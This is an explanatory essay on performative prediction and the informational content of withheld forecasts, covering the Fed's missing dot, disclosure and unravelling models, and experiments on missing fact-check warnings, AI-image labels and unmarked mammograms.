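# Why the Absence of a Published Forecast Is Informative, and What Counts as a World Without It

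## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about human affairs can alter the outcome it describes, because people read it and act on it. To measure this effect, we have to compare what happened after the forecast was published with what would have happened without it. This comparison is difficult because people who know that a forecaster exists, whether a person, an institution or an AI system, may also react when no forecast appears. The outcome after a withheld forecast can therefore differ from the outcome in a world where nobody was forecasting.

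### The missing dot

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, provided an example in 2026. Four times a year since 2012, it has published a chart called the dot plot, on which each of its policymakers anonymously marks the interest rate they judge appropriate for the end of the current year and of the years after it. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported that the 17 June chart had 18 dots, although the Fed has 19 policymakers. The Fed did not name the absentee (Miami Herald, 2026), but Kevin Warsh, its chairman since May, said at his press conference that afternoon that he had "refrained from offering any projections" of his own because of his long-held views on the exercise (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026).

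Despite that explanation, people asked what his dot would have shown. Cooper (2026) raised the question in *Fed Review-Jun 2026*, an analysis for the market-news firm MNI, and inferred from the press conference that Warsh did not sound like an advocate of a cut as the next move. There was some reason to wonder, because President Trump had picked Warsh expecting lower rates, Saphir reported, while only one of the 18 colleagues who submitted dots expected a cut before the end of the year. Nine expected to raise rates and eight expected no change.

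Warsh's missing dot changed the headline median, besides leaving readers to guess at his view. The 18 submitted dots were evenly split, so the median fell halfway between no change (3.625%) and a single increase (3.875%), and Cooper gives it as 3.75%. If Warsh had marked no change or a cut, the Fed would have announced a median of 3.625%. If he had marked an increase, it would have announced 3.875%.

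Cooper records that the peak interest rate implied by market prices rose by 0.19 percentage points that day. But the Fed also rewrote its policy statement and raised its inflation forecasts that afternoon, so we cannot tell how much of the rise the missing dot caused.

Warsh still submitted no forecasts in late October, according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* (2026). In September, Hoffman (2026) had raised the possibility that the Fed would stop publishing forecasts, in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*. If it did, its officials would still have opinions about interest rates, but readers would no longer see 18 dots and notice that a nineteenth was missing. Readers lack the chairman's forecast in either case, but they have a gap to interpret only when the other officials' forecasts are published.

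### Performative prediction

Warsh argues that the Fed should not guide the markets, because its forecasts have distorted the evidence its forecasters rely on. He told reporters that market prices are probably the most important information a central banker has, and that the Fed loses that information when markets only reflect what it has already said.

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when people's reactions to it change the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an action, as when a person apologizes by saying "I apologize." One of the paper's examples is a navigation system that predicts the fastest road away from a concert. Enough drivers follow the prediction to clog the road, so it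 is no longer the fastest.

A forecast can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Sometimes the purpose of a forecast is to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are at risk of not graduating in order to help them. If the help works, some of a district's pessimistic predictions will be wrong.

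A little notation makes the subject easier to handle. Write p for the probability that a forecaster publishes, and f(p) for the probability of the outcome once people have read p and acted on it. The rule f is the reaction function. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the response function and write it R.) Suppose that the outcome is the failure of a bank, that its depositors are nervous, and that

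f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If the forecaster publishes a failure probability of p = 0, the bank still fails with probability 0.2. Each ten percentage points added to the forecast frighten away enough depositors to raise the true probability by six points, so the true probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0.2 is therefore wrong, because publishing it raises the probability to 0.32. Correcting the forecast to 0.32 raises the probability to 0.392, and correcting it again raises the probability to about 0.435. Each correction leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 needs no correction, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast for which f(p) = p is called self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it.

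Reactions that work against the forecast can have a self-consistent point as well. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a standard case from the philosophical literature, which Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price, but the growers believe him and move their land to other uses, so the glut never comes. Suppose that when the economist publishes a probability p for the price drop, its actual probability becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If he announces 0.8, the actual probability is 0.32, but if he announces 0.5, it is also 0.5 and the forecast is correct.

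The reaction function gives a probability for each number the forecaster might publish, but not for publishing nothing. In the bank example, f(0) = 0.2 is the probability of failure after a confident announcement that the bank is safe, which is very different from no announcement. Suppose the bank would have failed with probability 0.3 without any forecast. Then the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 raised the probability of failure by 20 percentage points. If the probability without a forecast was already 0.5, the same forecast had no effect. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from a good record of accuracy which one happened.

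### Morgenstern's claim and the replies of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. His contemporaries were keen to apply new statistical methods to the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, Morgenstern objected that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome it predicted. He thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts in general and distinguished predicting social events from predicting natural ones.

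Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued formally in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast of prices can be correct even though publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year for elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the expected winner (the bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (the underdog effect).

Their argument can be shown on a graph with the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on the right edge at or below it, because no probability is above 1. A continuous curve between those edges must meet the diagonal at some point, where f(p) = p. This follows from the intermediate value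 theorem when there is one variable, and from Brouwer's fixed point theorem when there are several.

Unless f is continuous, there may be no forecast that remains correct once it is published. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank if the published probability of failure is at least 0.5 and otherwise stays out, and the bank fails with probability 0.1 after a rescue and 0.9 without one. Any forecast below 0.5 then leads to a failure probability of 0.9, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.1, so no published forecast is correct. Policies with such thresholds are common enough that Morgenstern's pessimism still applies in some cases.

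Later work both narrowed and widened the conditions under which a correct public prediction is possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 proofs established that such predictions exist but did not show how to find them. He supplies a method that does not need a continuous reaction function, provided that the forecaster may randomise and that "correct" means passing a chosen set of statistical tests on average. In the regulator example, if a forecaster alternates at random between 0.5 and a figure just below it, the bank will fail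 about half the time, which matches the average forecast.

Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this sort and still explain none of the variation in what happens, even when a different way of forecasting would have led to more predictable outcomes. Self-consistency guarantees only that forecast and outcome agree, not that the forecast had little effect on the outcome.

### The private prediction, and what it leaves out

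Measuring how far a published forecast moved the outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which only the forecaster reads and which therefore cannot change events, from a public one, which can. The private prediction describes what will happen if the forecaster publishes nothing, so it serves as "the world without the forecast".

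Philosophers used the same comparison in their definitions. Buck counted a prediction as reflexive, the older word for performative, only if its truth or falsity would have been different had its publication status been different. A published prediction is therefore compared with the case in which it stayed private. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, loosened this condition to require only a change in probability "from what it would be if not disseminated".

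The comparison seems natural in one of Kopec's examples. Smith leads Jones by nine votes in a presidential election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If a respected analyst says nothing, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him, and Smith then needs all ten coins. Her announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from 1 in 1,024 to 1,023 in 1,024.

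The calculation is sound given its assumptions, one of which is that Kopec's voters behave as though there were no analyst when she says nothing. That is reasonable if they have never heard of her or do not know that she has studied the race. It is less safe if she publishes a forecast before every election and the country is waiting for this one. Voters could then notice and discuss her silence, as analysts who follow the Fed noticed the missing dot, and some might change their plans because of it. The phrase "if not disseminated" does not distinguish between these two situations.

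Harel objects instead that such definitions depend on what would have happened if a published prediction had stayed private, which scientists cannot observe. He proposes comparing a theory's predictions at two dates, asking whether they were true at the earlier one and became false at the later one, after people had come to believe them. Scientists can observe both outcomes, but they must still show that people's reaction, and nothing else that changed between the dates, made the later prediction fail.

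A forecast's audience is the people who may see it and whose actions affect the outcome. Their prior belief is what they believe about the outcome before learning something new, and their posterior belief is what they believe afterward. A published forecast can change what they believe. The absence of a forecast can too, if they think the forecaster's decision whether to publish depended at all on what the forecast contained. The effect of that absence depends largely on what the audience knows or guesses about the publication policy, the rule by which the forecaster decides whether to publish.

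Warsh announced that he would submit no projections while the exercise kept its present form, whatever he thought about interest rates. Investors who take him at his word learn nothing about rates from his missing projection. Those who suspect him of avoiding an awkward disclosure may think they have learned a good deal. Markets can still move when guidance is withheld. After the October meeting, the investor Ali Hassan said in Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* that the refusal "risks being self-defeating", because short-term bonds had rallied and so loosened the market restraint Warsh was counting on. Hassan is one investor interpreting one day's trading, but he treats withheld guidance as having effects of its own.

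A baseline is the state of the world with which one compares the published forecast to measure its influence. In the bank example, the baseline supplies the figure of 0.3. There are four main candidates. In the first, no forecaster exists and nobody expects a forecast. In the second, the forecaster exists but stays silent, for instance because a chance device has hidden its answer. In the third, the forecaster publishes something meaningless, such as a random string of letters. The fourth is the prior consensus, what the audience believed about the outcome before the forecaster said anything.

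These may all give the same figure for the bank, or they may give four different ones, which would imply four different amounts of influence for the forecast. Is "the world without the forecast" well defined, meaning that it describes one state of affairs and one probability? When it isn't, which baseline should someone use to work out what a forecast did?

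## How silence carries information

Depositors who hear nothing from a forecaster can compare how likely that silence would be if their bank were sound with how likely it would be if the bank were weak. If the probabilities differ, the silence is evidence about the bank, even if the forecaster didn't intend it to be. Otherwise, it gives depositors no reason to change their minds.

### The condition for an uninformative silence

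Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write P(s) for the probability that the audience gives to a state s, such as "the bank is weak", before the silence. Write P(silence | s) for the probability of silence if s is true, and P(silence) for the overall probability of silence, averaged over all the states. After the silence, the audience should believe s with probability

P(s | silence) = P(s) × P(silence | s) / P(silence).

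The posterior P(s | silence) equals the prior P(s) only if P(silence | s) = P(silence). Silence therefore leaves every belief unchanged only if it is equally likely in every state. The converse also holds, because if silence has the same probability c in every state, its overall probability is also c and the two terms cancel.

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Milgrom (1981) derived the same condition for news of any kind. He calls a signal neutral if it leaves every possible prior unchanged, and good news if it becomes more probable as the quality of the thing in question rises. For example, if a system's failure rate is unknown, a period without failure is good news even though the observer has seen nothing happen, because such a period is more probable when the system is reliable.

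### The bank example

Suppose that 10% of banks are weak and the rest are sound. A forecaster examines every bank, and any report it publishes correctly identifies the bank as weak or sound. But it publishes nothing about 5% of the sound banks and 50% of the weak ones, and depositors know these rates.

Out of 1,000 banks, 100 are weak, and the forecaster is silent about 50 of them. It is also silent about 45 of the 900 sound banks. So 50 of the 95 banks without a report, or 52.6%, are weak. A depositor who gave her bank a 10% chance of being weak should, if it has no report, now think it slightly more likely to be weak than sound.

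The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the silence, the odds of weakness were 1 to 9. Silence is ten times as likely for a weak bank as for a sound one, so the odds become 10 to 9. This factor of ten is called the likelihood ratio, and it alone determines how far the odds move. How often the forecaster is silent doesn't matter if the ratio stays the same, as a few alternative policies show.

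| Silent on sound banks | Silent on weak banks | Share of all banks without a report | Probability of weakness after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 45.5% | 1.1% |

The last row reverses the original policy. The forecaster now reports nearly every weak bank but confirms only half of the sound ones as sound, much as a warning service would. Of the 455 banks without a report, five are weak, so silence now lowers the probability that a bank is weak from 10% to 1.1%.

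Under the original policy, silence is bad news, so the existence of a report must be good news. The forecaster publishes 905 reports, 50 of them about weak banks. A depositor who learns that a report on her bank exists, but has not opened it, should lower her estimate of the probability that the bank is weak from 10% to 5.5%. The estimates after silence and after publication, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 10%.

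The calculation depends on the policy that depositors attribute to the forecaster, not on its reason for being silent. It may have wanted to protect weak banks, or weak banks may send in their accounts late. If depositors think the original and reversed policies are equally likely, they expect silence with a probability of 27.5% whether the bank is weak or sound, so their estimate of the chance that it is weak stays at 10%. They do learn about the forecaster, because the reversed policy produces silence far more often. After one silence, they should raise the probability that it follows the reversed policy from 50% to 83%. If the forecaster is then silent about a second bank, they should be reassured and put that bank's chance of being weak at about 3%.

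The audience may also be forecasters. Lukyanov (2025), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two experts who each forecast whether something will happen and can revise the forecast once. Before one of them revises, a platform may show her the other's first forecast. The platform announces in advance how often it will reveal an agreement and how often a disagreement. Suppose her colleague is right 70% of the time, and the platform reveals half of the agreements and none of the disagreements. If her first forecast was right, she sees nothing with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If it was wrong, her colleague agrees with her only 30% of the time, so she sees nothing with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that she was right by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76. If the platform revealed every agreement, silence would lower her confidence as much as seeing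 the disagreement.

The platform in Lukyanov's model produces this effect on purpose. Experts hesitate to change their minds because doing so may make them look incompetent, and silence that suggests disagreement makes them more willing to follow new evidence. The benefit is small: in his illustrative case, about three more correct decisions per thousand than under full disclosure. If the platform hides agreements and disagreements equally often, its silence leaves the experts' beliefs unchanged, as in the third row of the table.

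### Unravelling

In the bank example, the forecaster's policy was given. Economists have also studied forecasters who choose what to publish and want the audience to think well of something, when the audience knows this. Under certain assumptions, such a forecaster cannot hide anything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can keep quiet or make a vague statement, but he is not allowed to lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

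The same reasoning applies to a company's forecast of its own value. Suppose investors know only that the value lies between 0 and 1, and consider every figure in that range equally likely. The manager knows the true figure, can prove it at no cost, and wants a high share price.

1. Suppose investors value a silent company at the overall average, 0.5. Every manager whose company is worth more than 0.5 then publishes, to get a better price.
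2. The companies still silent are worth between 0 and 0.5, and their average is 0.25. Once investors realise this, they pay 0.25 for a silent company.
3. Managers with companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 now publish too, and the average among the silent falls to 0.125.
4. Each further round halves the price of silence. After ten rounds it is below 0.001, and only a manager whose company is worth nothing has no reason to publish.

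Economists call this unravelling. The rounds are steps of reasoning that investors and managers can go through before anyone publishes or withholds anything. Grossman stresses that buyers don't need past experience with the seller, because they can work out which sellers would gain by staying quiet.

Milgrom reaches the same conclusion without the rounds, in a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. The salesman hides data only if the buyer's estimate of quality is then at least as high as it would be after full disclosure. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so if he overestimates some products, he must underestimate others. But the salesman would correct any underestimate by disclosing his data. The buyer therefore makes no overestimates either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude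 "extreme skepticism".

The conclusion depends on five premises. The forecaster must be unable to publish a false report, either because someone can verify it or because a law deters lying. Publishing must cost nothing. The audience must know that the forecaster has the information. It must also know which way the forecaster wants to shift the audience's beliefs. Finally, it must follow the reasoning through to the end. Experimenters have tested this last premise.

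The premise about verification fits probabilities less well than it fits apples and diamonds, which a buyer can count and weigh. If a forecaster gives a bank a 2% chance of failing and the bank fails, the failure doesn't prove that the forecaster lied. A forecaster who wants to hide pessimism might therefore publish false reassurance instead of keeping quiet. Unravelling applies more directly to the evidence behind a forecast, such as a bank's capital and losses, or to a forecast that an auditor has confirmed the forecaster actually made.

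How an audience should interpret a forecaster's silence depends on what the forecaster wants it to believe. A bank that publishes forecasts about itself wants depositors to be calm, so they should take its silence as bad news. An investor who has bet against the bank wants depositors to worry, so he will publish any evidence of weakness he has, and his silence is mildly reassuring. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) analyzes a sender who wants the audience's estimate to be high, and notes that the analysis also applies to one who wants it to be low. If the audience doesn't know which kind of sender it faces, it cannot begin the chain of inferences.

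Unravelling makes it harder for a regulator to protect weak banks by keeping quiet about them. If it publishes a report on every sound bank, depositors will know that any bank without one is weak. In the bank example, the probability of weakness after silence is 52.6% rather than 100% only because 45 sound banks also lack a report.

### Forecasters who may have nothing to publish

The third premise fails whenever the forecaster may not know the answer and cannot prove that it doesn't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that some silence then remains. Suppose the manager of the company worth between 0 and 1 knows its value only with probability q. An informed manager publishes values above some threshold t and hides those below it by pretending to be uninformed. Silent managers are either uninformed (a share 1 − q of all managers, with companies worth 1/2 on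 average) or informed with low values (a share qt, with companies worth t/2 on average). A manager at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t must equal the average value of a silent company: t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]. This rearranges to qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0. For q = 0.5 the solution is t = 0.41, so informed managers hide any value below 0.41, and investors pay 0.41 for a silent company. An uninformed manager also gets 0.41, although his company is worth 0.5 on average. The threshold falls to 0.24 at q = 0.9 and to 0.09 at q = 0.99. As *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes, Dye's sender discloses more as he becomes more likely to have evidence, and unravelling is complete when he is certain to have it.

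*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect in a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. If a forecaster's analyses always succeed, readers cannot attribute the forecaster's silence to an inconclusive analysis.

The cost of publishing also keeps some managers silent. Suppose every manager knows his company's value, but publishing lowers that value to investors by 0.1. In equilibrium, managers with values below 0.2 stay silent, and the average value of a silent company is 0.1. A manager at exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 whether he publishes or not. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this model and Dye's as special cases of one theory, in which a manager with no information is one whose cost of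 publishing is infinite.

They also show that investors may have several consistent ways to value the same silence. In their example, publishing costs 3, a third of companies come from a group with a median value of about 2.7, and the rest come from a group with a median of about 7.4. If investors pay 2.9 for a silent company, every company worth more than 5.9 publishes. Most of the silent companies are then from the poorer group, and silent companies are worth 2.9 on average. If investors pay 5.8, companies worth up to 8.8 stay silent, including most of the better group, and the average is 5.8. A price of 3.7 is also consistent. Investors could therefore know the cost, the range of values and the managers' motives, but still need to know how other investors value silence before they can value it themselves. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that markets should settle on the highest of the three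 prices, because every manager who gains from it has a reason to propose it. In Dye's model, where the only obstacle to disclosure is that the manager may be uninformed, only one price is consistent.

Real companies are less predictable than either simple model implies. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their theory to managers' published earnings forecasts and found a substantial number of negative surprises, which single-threshold models rule out. They attribute these to publishing costs that differ between companies and are known only to the manager. A company with bad news and low costs publishes, while one with good news and high costs may not, so an investor who assumes that every silent company has bad news will often be wrong.

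### Three things silence can reveal

The audience may learn from silence about the outcome, such as whether the bank will fail, about what the forecaster knows, or about what the forecaster thinks publication would do. The audience's beliefs about any one of these can change without the others changing, and that can be enough to change how people act.

Dye's model already includes both the company's value and whether the manager knows it. At q = 0.5, investors initially think the manager is equally likely to be informed or uninformed. About 71% of silent managers are uninformed, and the other 29% are hiding a low value. Silence therefore makes investors more confident that the manager doesn't know the value, and lowers their estimate of it from 0.5 to 0.41. Silence is more likely to mean concealment when the manager was more likely to be informed to begin with.

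Silence can also reveal only that the forecaster does not know whether a bank is sound. If a forecaster publishes whenever its analysis succeeds, and the analysis fails equally often for sound and weak banks, a depositor who hears nothing should keep her estimate at 10%. But she now knows that the forecaster could not assess her bank, and she may look for other advice or move some of her savings while she waits.

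Models of company disclosure usually assume that publication does not affect the outcome, so they leave out the forecaster's view of what publication would do. Dye, for example, considered only information whose release would affect a company's share price but not its future earnings. But a forecast about a bank may start a run, and the forecaster may withhold it because of how it expects depositors to react, whatever it thinks of the bank. Depositors who suspect this can draw conclusions about each other from the silence.

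Suppose that half of all banks have nervous depositors, who would rush to withdraw their money after any report that was less than glowing, and that nervousness is unrelated to whether the bank is sound. The forecaster knows which banks these are and is silent about 40% of them, but about only 10% of banks with calm depositors, treating sound and weak banks alike. Silence then leaves the probability that a bank is weak at 10%, so by the Bayesian test it carries no information about soundness. But it raises the probability that the bank's depositors are nervous from 50% to 80%. A depositor who trusts the bank completely but fears a run by the others now has a reason to withdraw her money first.

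The condition for uninformative silence is therefore stricter than it first appears, because a state has to describe everything that the audience's decisions depend on, including what other people are likely to do. Silence that reveals nothing about the bank's strength can still affect whether it fails by changing what people expect others to do.

### When silence becomes noticeable

An audience can't react to a missing forecast until it has reason to think the forecast should have appeared, and a schedule provides that reason. In the original bank example, if the forecaster releases its reports evenly over 30 days, then by day 15 it has published on 47.5% of the sound banks and 25% of the weak ones. A depositor still waiting should put her bank's chance of being weak at 13.7%, a little above the original 10%, because most banks of both kinds still have no report. That chance rises to 29.6%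 by day 27 and 52.6% by the end of day 30, so more than half of the increase comes in the last three days. If she didn't know the final day, she couldn't tell a late report from one that will never come, and her suspicion would grow more slowly.

Companies can create such expectations through their own habits. *The Timing and Frequency of Corporate Disclosures* (Marinovic and Varas, 2014) models a firm that withholds even favourable information for a while because disclosure is costly. In equilibrium, the firm settles into a regular pattern of announcements. Its share price drops sharply if it misses an announcement investors expect, but not when it is silent between announcements.

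A direct request for a forecast makes silence informative, just as a publication schedule does. A forecaster that has never said whether or when it will publish can stay quiet about a bank for years without alarming anyone. But once a journalist publicly asks whether the bank is safe and the forecaster declines to answer, depositors will try to interpret the refusal and will compare it with how the forecaster answered questions about other banks.

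## How people responded when an expected forecast or warning did not appear

The bank depositors described so far all apply Bayes' rule correctly. Real people may overlook a missing forecast, or notice it and draw too weak or too strong a conclusion. Researchers have studied their reactions in laboratory games, news feeds, breast-cancer screening and the stock market. A few more cases come from central banks and companies that left out forecasts people were waiting for.

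### A game with a secret number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument, which predicts that an audience will take silence to mean the worst. In their game, a sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is accurate, and the sender earns more when it is high. If both players reason this through fully, the sender reveals every number above 1, and a receiver who is shown nothing guesses 1.

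The players did not go that far. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they expected of each other, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many weren't sceptical enough about withheld numbers.

This suggests that senders withheld numbers because they benefited from it. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 when they are shown nothing. A sender with a 1 or a 2 then gains by staying silent, while a sender with a 3 or more does better by revealing the number. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average, and senders have no reason to change what they do until receivers change their guess.

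The receivers almost certainly noticed the silence, since they had nothing else to look at, but they misjudged who would choose to be silent. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. People outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback, because a forecaster that withholds a forecast usually keeps it private afterwards.

### Headlines without a warning

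Fact-checkers attach warnings to some false stories and miss many others. When a headline has no warning, readers can't tell whether fact-checkers approved it or never looked at it. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a Bayesian model to show that a missing warning should make readers trust a headline more, whatever they first believed about it and however often they think fact-checkers examine headlines or make mistakes. They then tested this prediction in two experiments.

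For the first, they recruited 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, 12 true and 12 fabricated. The control group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the fabricated headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 presidential election.

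On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated the false headlines 0.220 on average. Warnings lowered this to 0.187. But participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings 0.229 and the true headlines 0.542, compared with 0.530 for true headlines in the control group. These increases are very small, about a third the size of the warning's effect, but they are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

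Bayes' rule gives a rough check on whether participants underreacted to the missing warning. Half of the false headlines and all of the true ones had no warning, so its absence doubled the odds that a headline was true. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, which they only roughly are, a headline rated 0.220 should have risen to 0.361. But nobody had told the participants what share of false headlines the fact-checkers had caught. Someone who thought it was 5% should have raised the rating only to 0.229, which is what Pennycook and colleagues observed. So the small increase does not prove that participants reasoned badly. They may have thought the fact-checkers caught few false headlines, or they may not have noticed the rather subtle warnings.

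The second experiment, in February 2019, removed much of this doubt. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content. Pennycook and colleagues told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what it meant for a headline to have a label or not. The warning was now the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. A third group saw "TRUE" stamps as well. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline.

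| Group | False, no stamp | True, no stamp | Stamped "FALSE" | Stamped "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no stamps | 29.8% | 40.9% | – | – |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 36.2% | 44.5% | 16.1% | – |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 26.9% | 35.2% | 13.7% | 46.0% |

In the group with "FALSE" stamps only, a true headline was four times as likely as a false one to have no stamp. A reader who thought a headline had a 50% chance of being true should therefore have raised her estimate to 80% when she saw no stamp. A "TRUE" stamp from a reliable checker should have raised it to nearly 100%. Yet the missing "FALSE" stamp increased sharing about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did.

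When asked afterwards, 38.3% of this group said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. If Snopes had checked true and false headlines at the same rate, 60% of the unstamped ones would have been verified. It was therefore a mistake to assume either that all of them had been verified or that none had been checked.

In the third group, a quarter of the false headlines and a quarter of the true ones had no stamp. This meets the condition for an uninformative silence, so people should have shared the unstamped headlines as often as the control group did. The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, and only 16.0% of the group still thought that unstamped headlines had been verified. But people shared unstamped headlines slightly less than the control group did, whether the headlines were true or false. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends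 on more than perceived accuracy. People may also worry about what their friends will think of them.

Members of the control group in this second experiment knew that Snopes had checked most of the headlines and that they would see none of the results. The absence of a warning therefore told them nothing about any particular headline, but they were not quite in a world without fact-checkers. The control group in the first experiment saw no warnings and had not been told that any headlines had been checked, so it is closer to a world in which nobody was checking.

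Warnings can increase the circulation of false news if they cover too little of it. In the second experiment, a warning cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing warning raised it by 6.4 points. At those rates, fact-checkers would have to flag about 32% of false headlines before total sharing fell. Pennycook and colleagues give a similar figure of one-third, but add that a missing warning may have a smaller effect when people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

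Delay has the same effect as incomplete coverage. According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days to add the warning after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, readers saw the story without a warning while other stories carried one.

Both experiments surveyed people about headlines, and the sharing was hypothetical. Pennycook and colleagues would have preferred to test warnings on Facebook, but the company had made independent studies extremely difficult.

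### Unlabelled pictures beside labelled AI images

Labels on AI-generated images raise the same difficulty, since no platform can label all of them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that most earlier research on such labels dealt with text, but two recent studies looked at images, including what happens to unlabeled ones.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran a preregistered survey experiment in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Both of the labelling methods they tested made AI-generated images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Participants who had seen labelled images also rated unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of a missing label was therefore about a fifth the size of the effect of a label, a smaller ratio than for warnings in the headline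 experiments.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Here too, labelling only some of the AI-generated images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share the posts that carried them, even when their claims were true. Participants seem to have treated a label about an image's origin as a judgment of the news's accuracy. If so, they may also take a missing label as support for the claim beside the image.

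These small effects could grow as labelling improves. If platforms label half of all AI-generated images and no real photographs, the absence of a label doubles the odds that a picture is real. If they label 90%, it multiplies the odds by ten. Fewer fakes then go unlabelled, but a viewer who reasons correctly will find each of those more convincing.

### Mammograms that the computer left unmarked

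In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how British film readers, professionals who examine breast X-rays for signs of cancer, responded when a computer aid missed a tumour. The aid marks areas that deserve a closer look, but its designers did not intend an absence of marks to mean that the patient is healthy.

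An earlier trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found that the aid made no significant difference to the readers' average performance. Only about 16 of those cases were cancers that the aid had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases in which missed cancers made up a much larger share. Thirty of the patients had cancer. The aid had marked the tumour in ten of them, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and marked nothing in the other nine.

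Twenty readers examined the set of X-rays with the aid's output. They recalled so few of the cancer patients for further tests that Alberdi and colleagues suspected the cases might be too hard, so the researchers showed the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the aid. The table gives the share of correct decisions, where a correct decision is to recall a patient with cancer or not to recall a healthy one.

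| Cases | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, tumour marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was largest for the cancers the aid did not mark. No reader with the aid recalled two of these patients, while six of the 19 readers without it recalled one of them and four recalled the other. The low score was partly due to the difficulty of the cases. Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers afterwards, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on an X-ray. Excluding those six cancers, readers made correct decisions about 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

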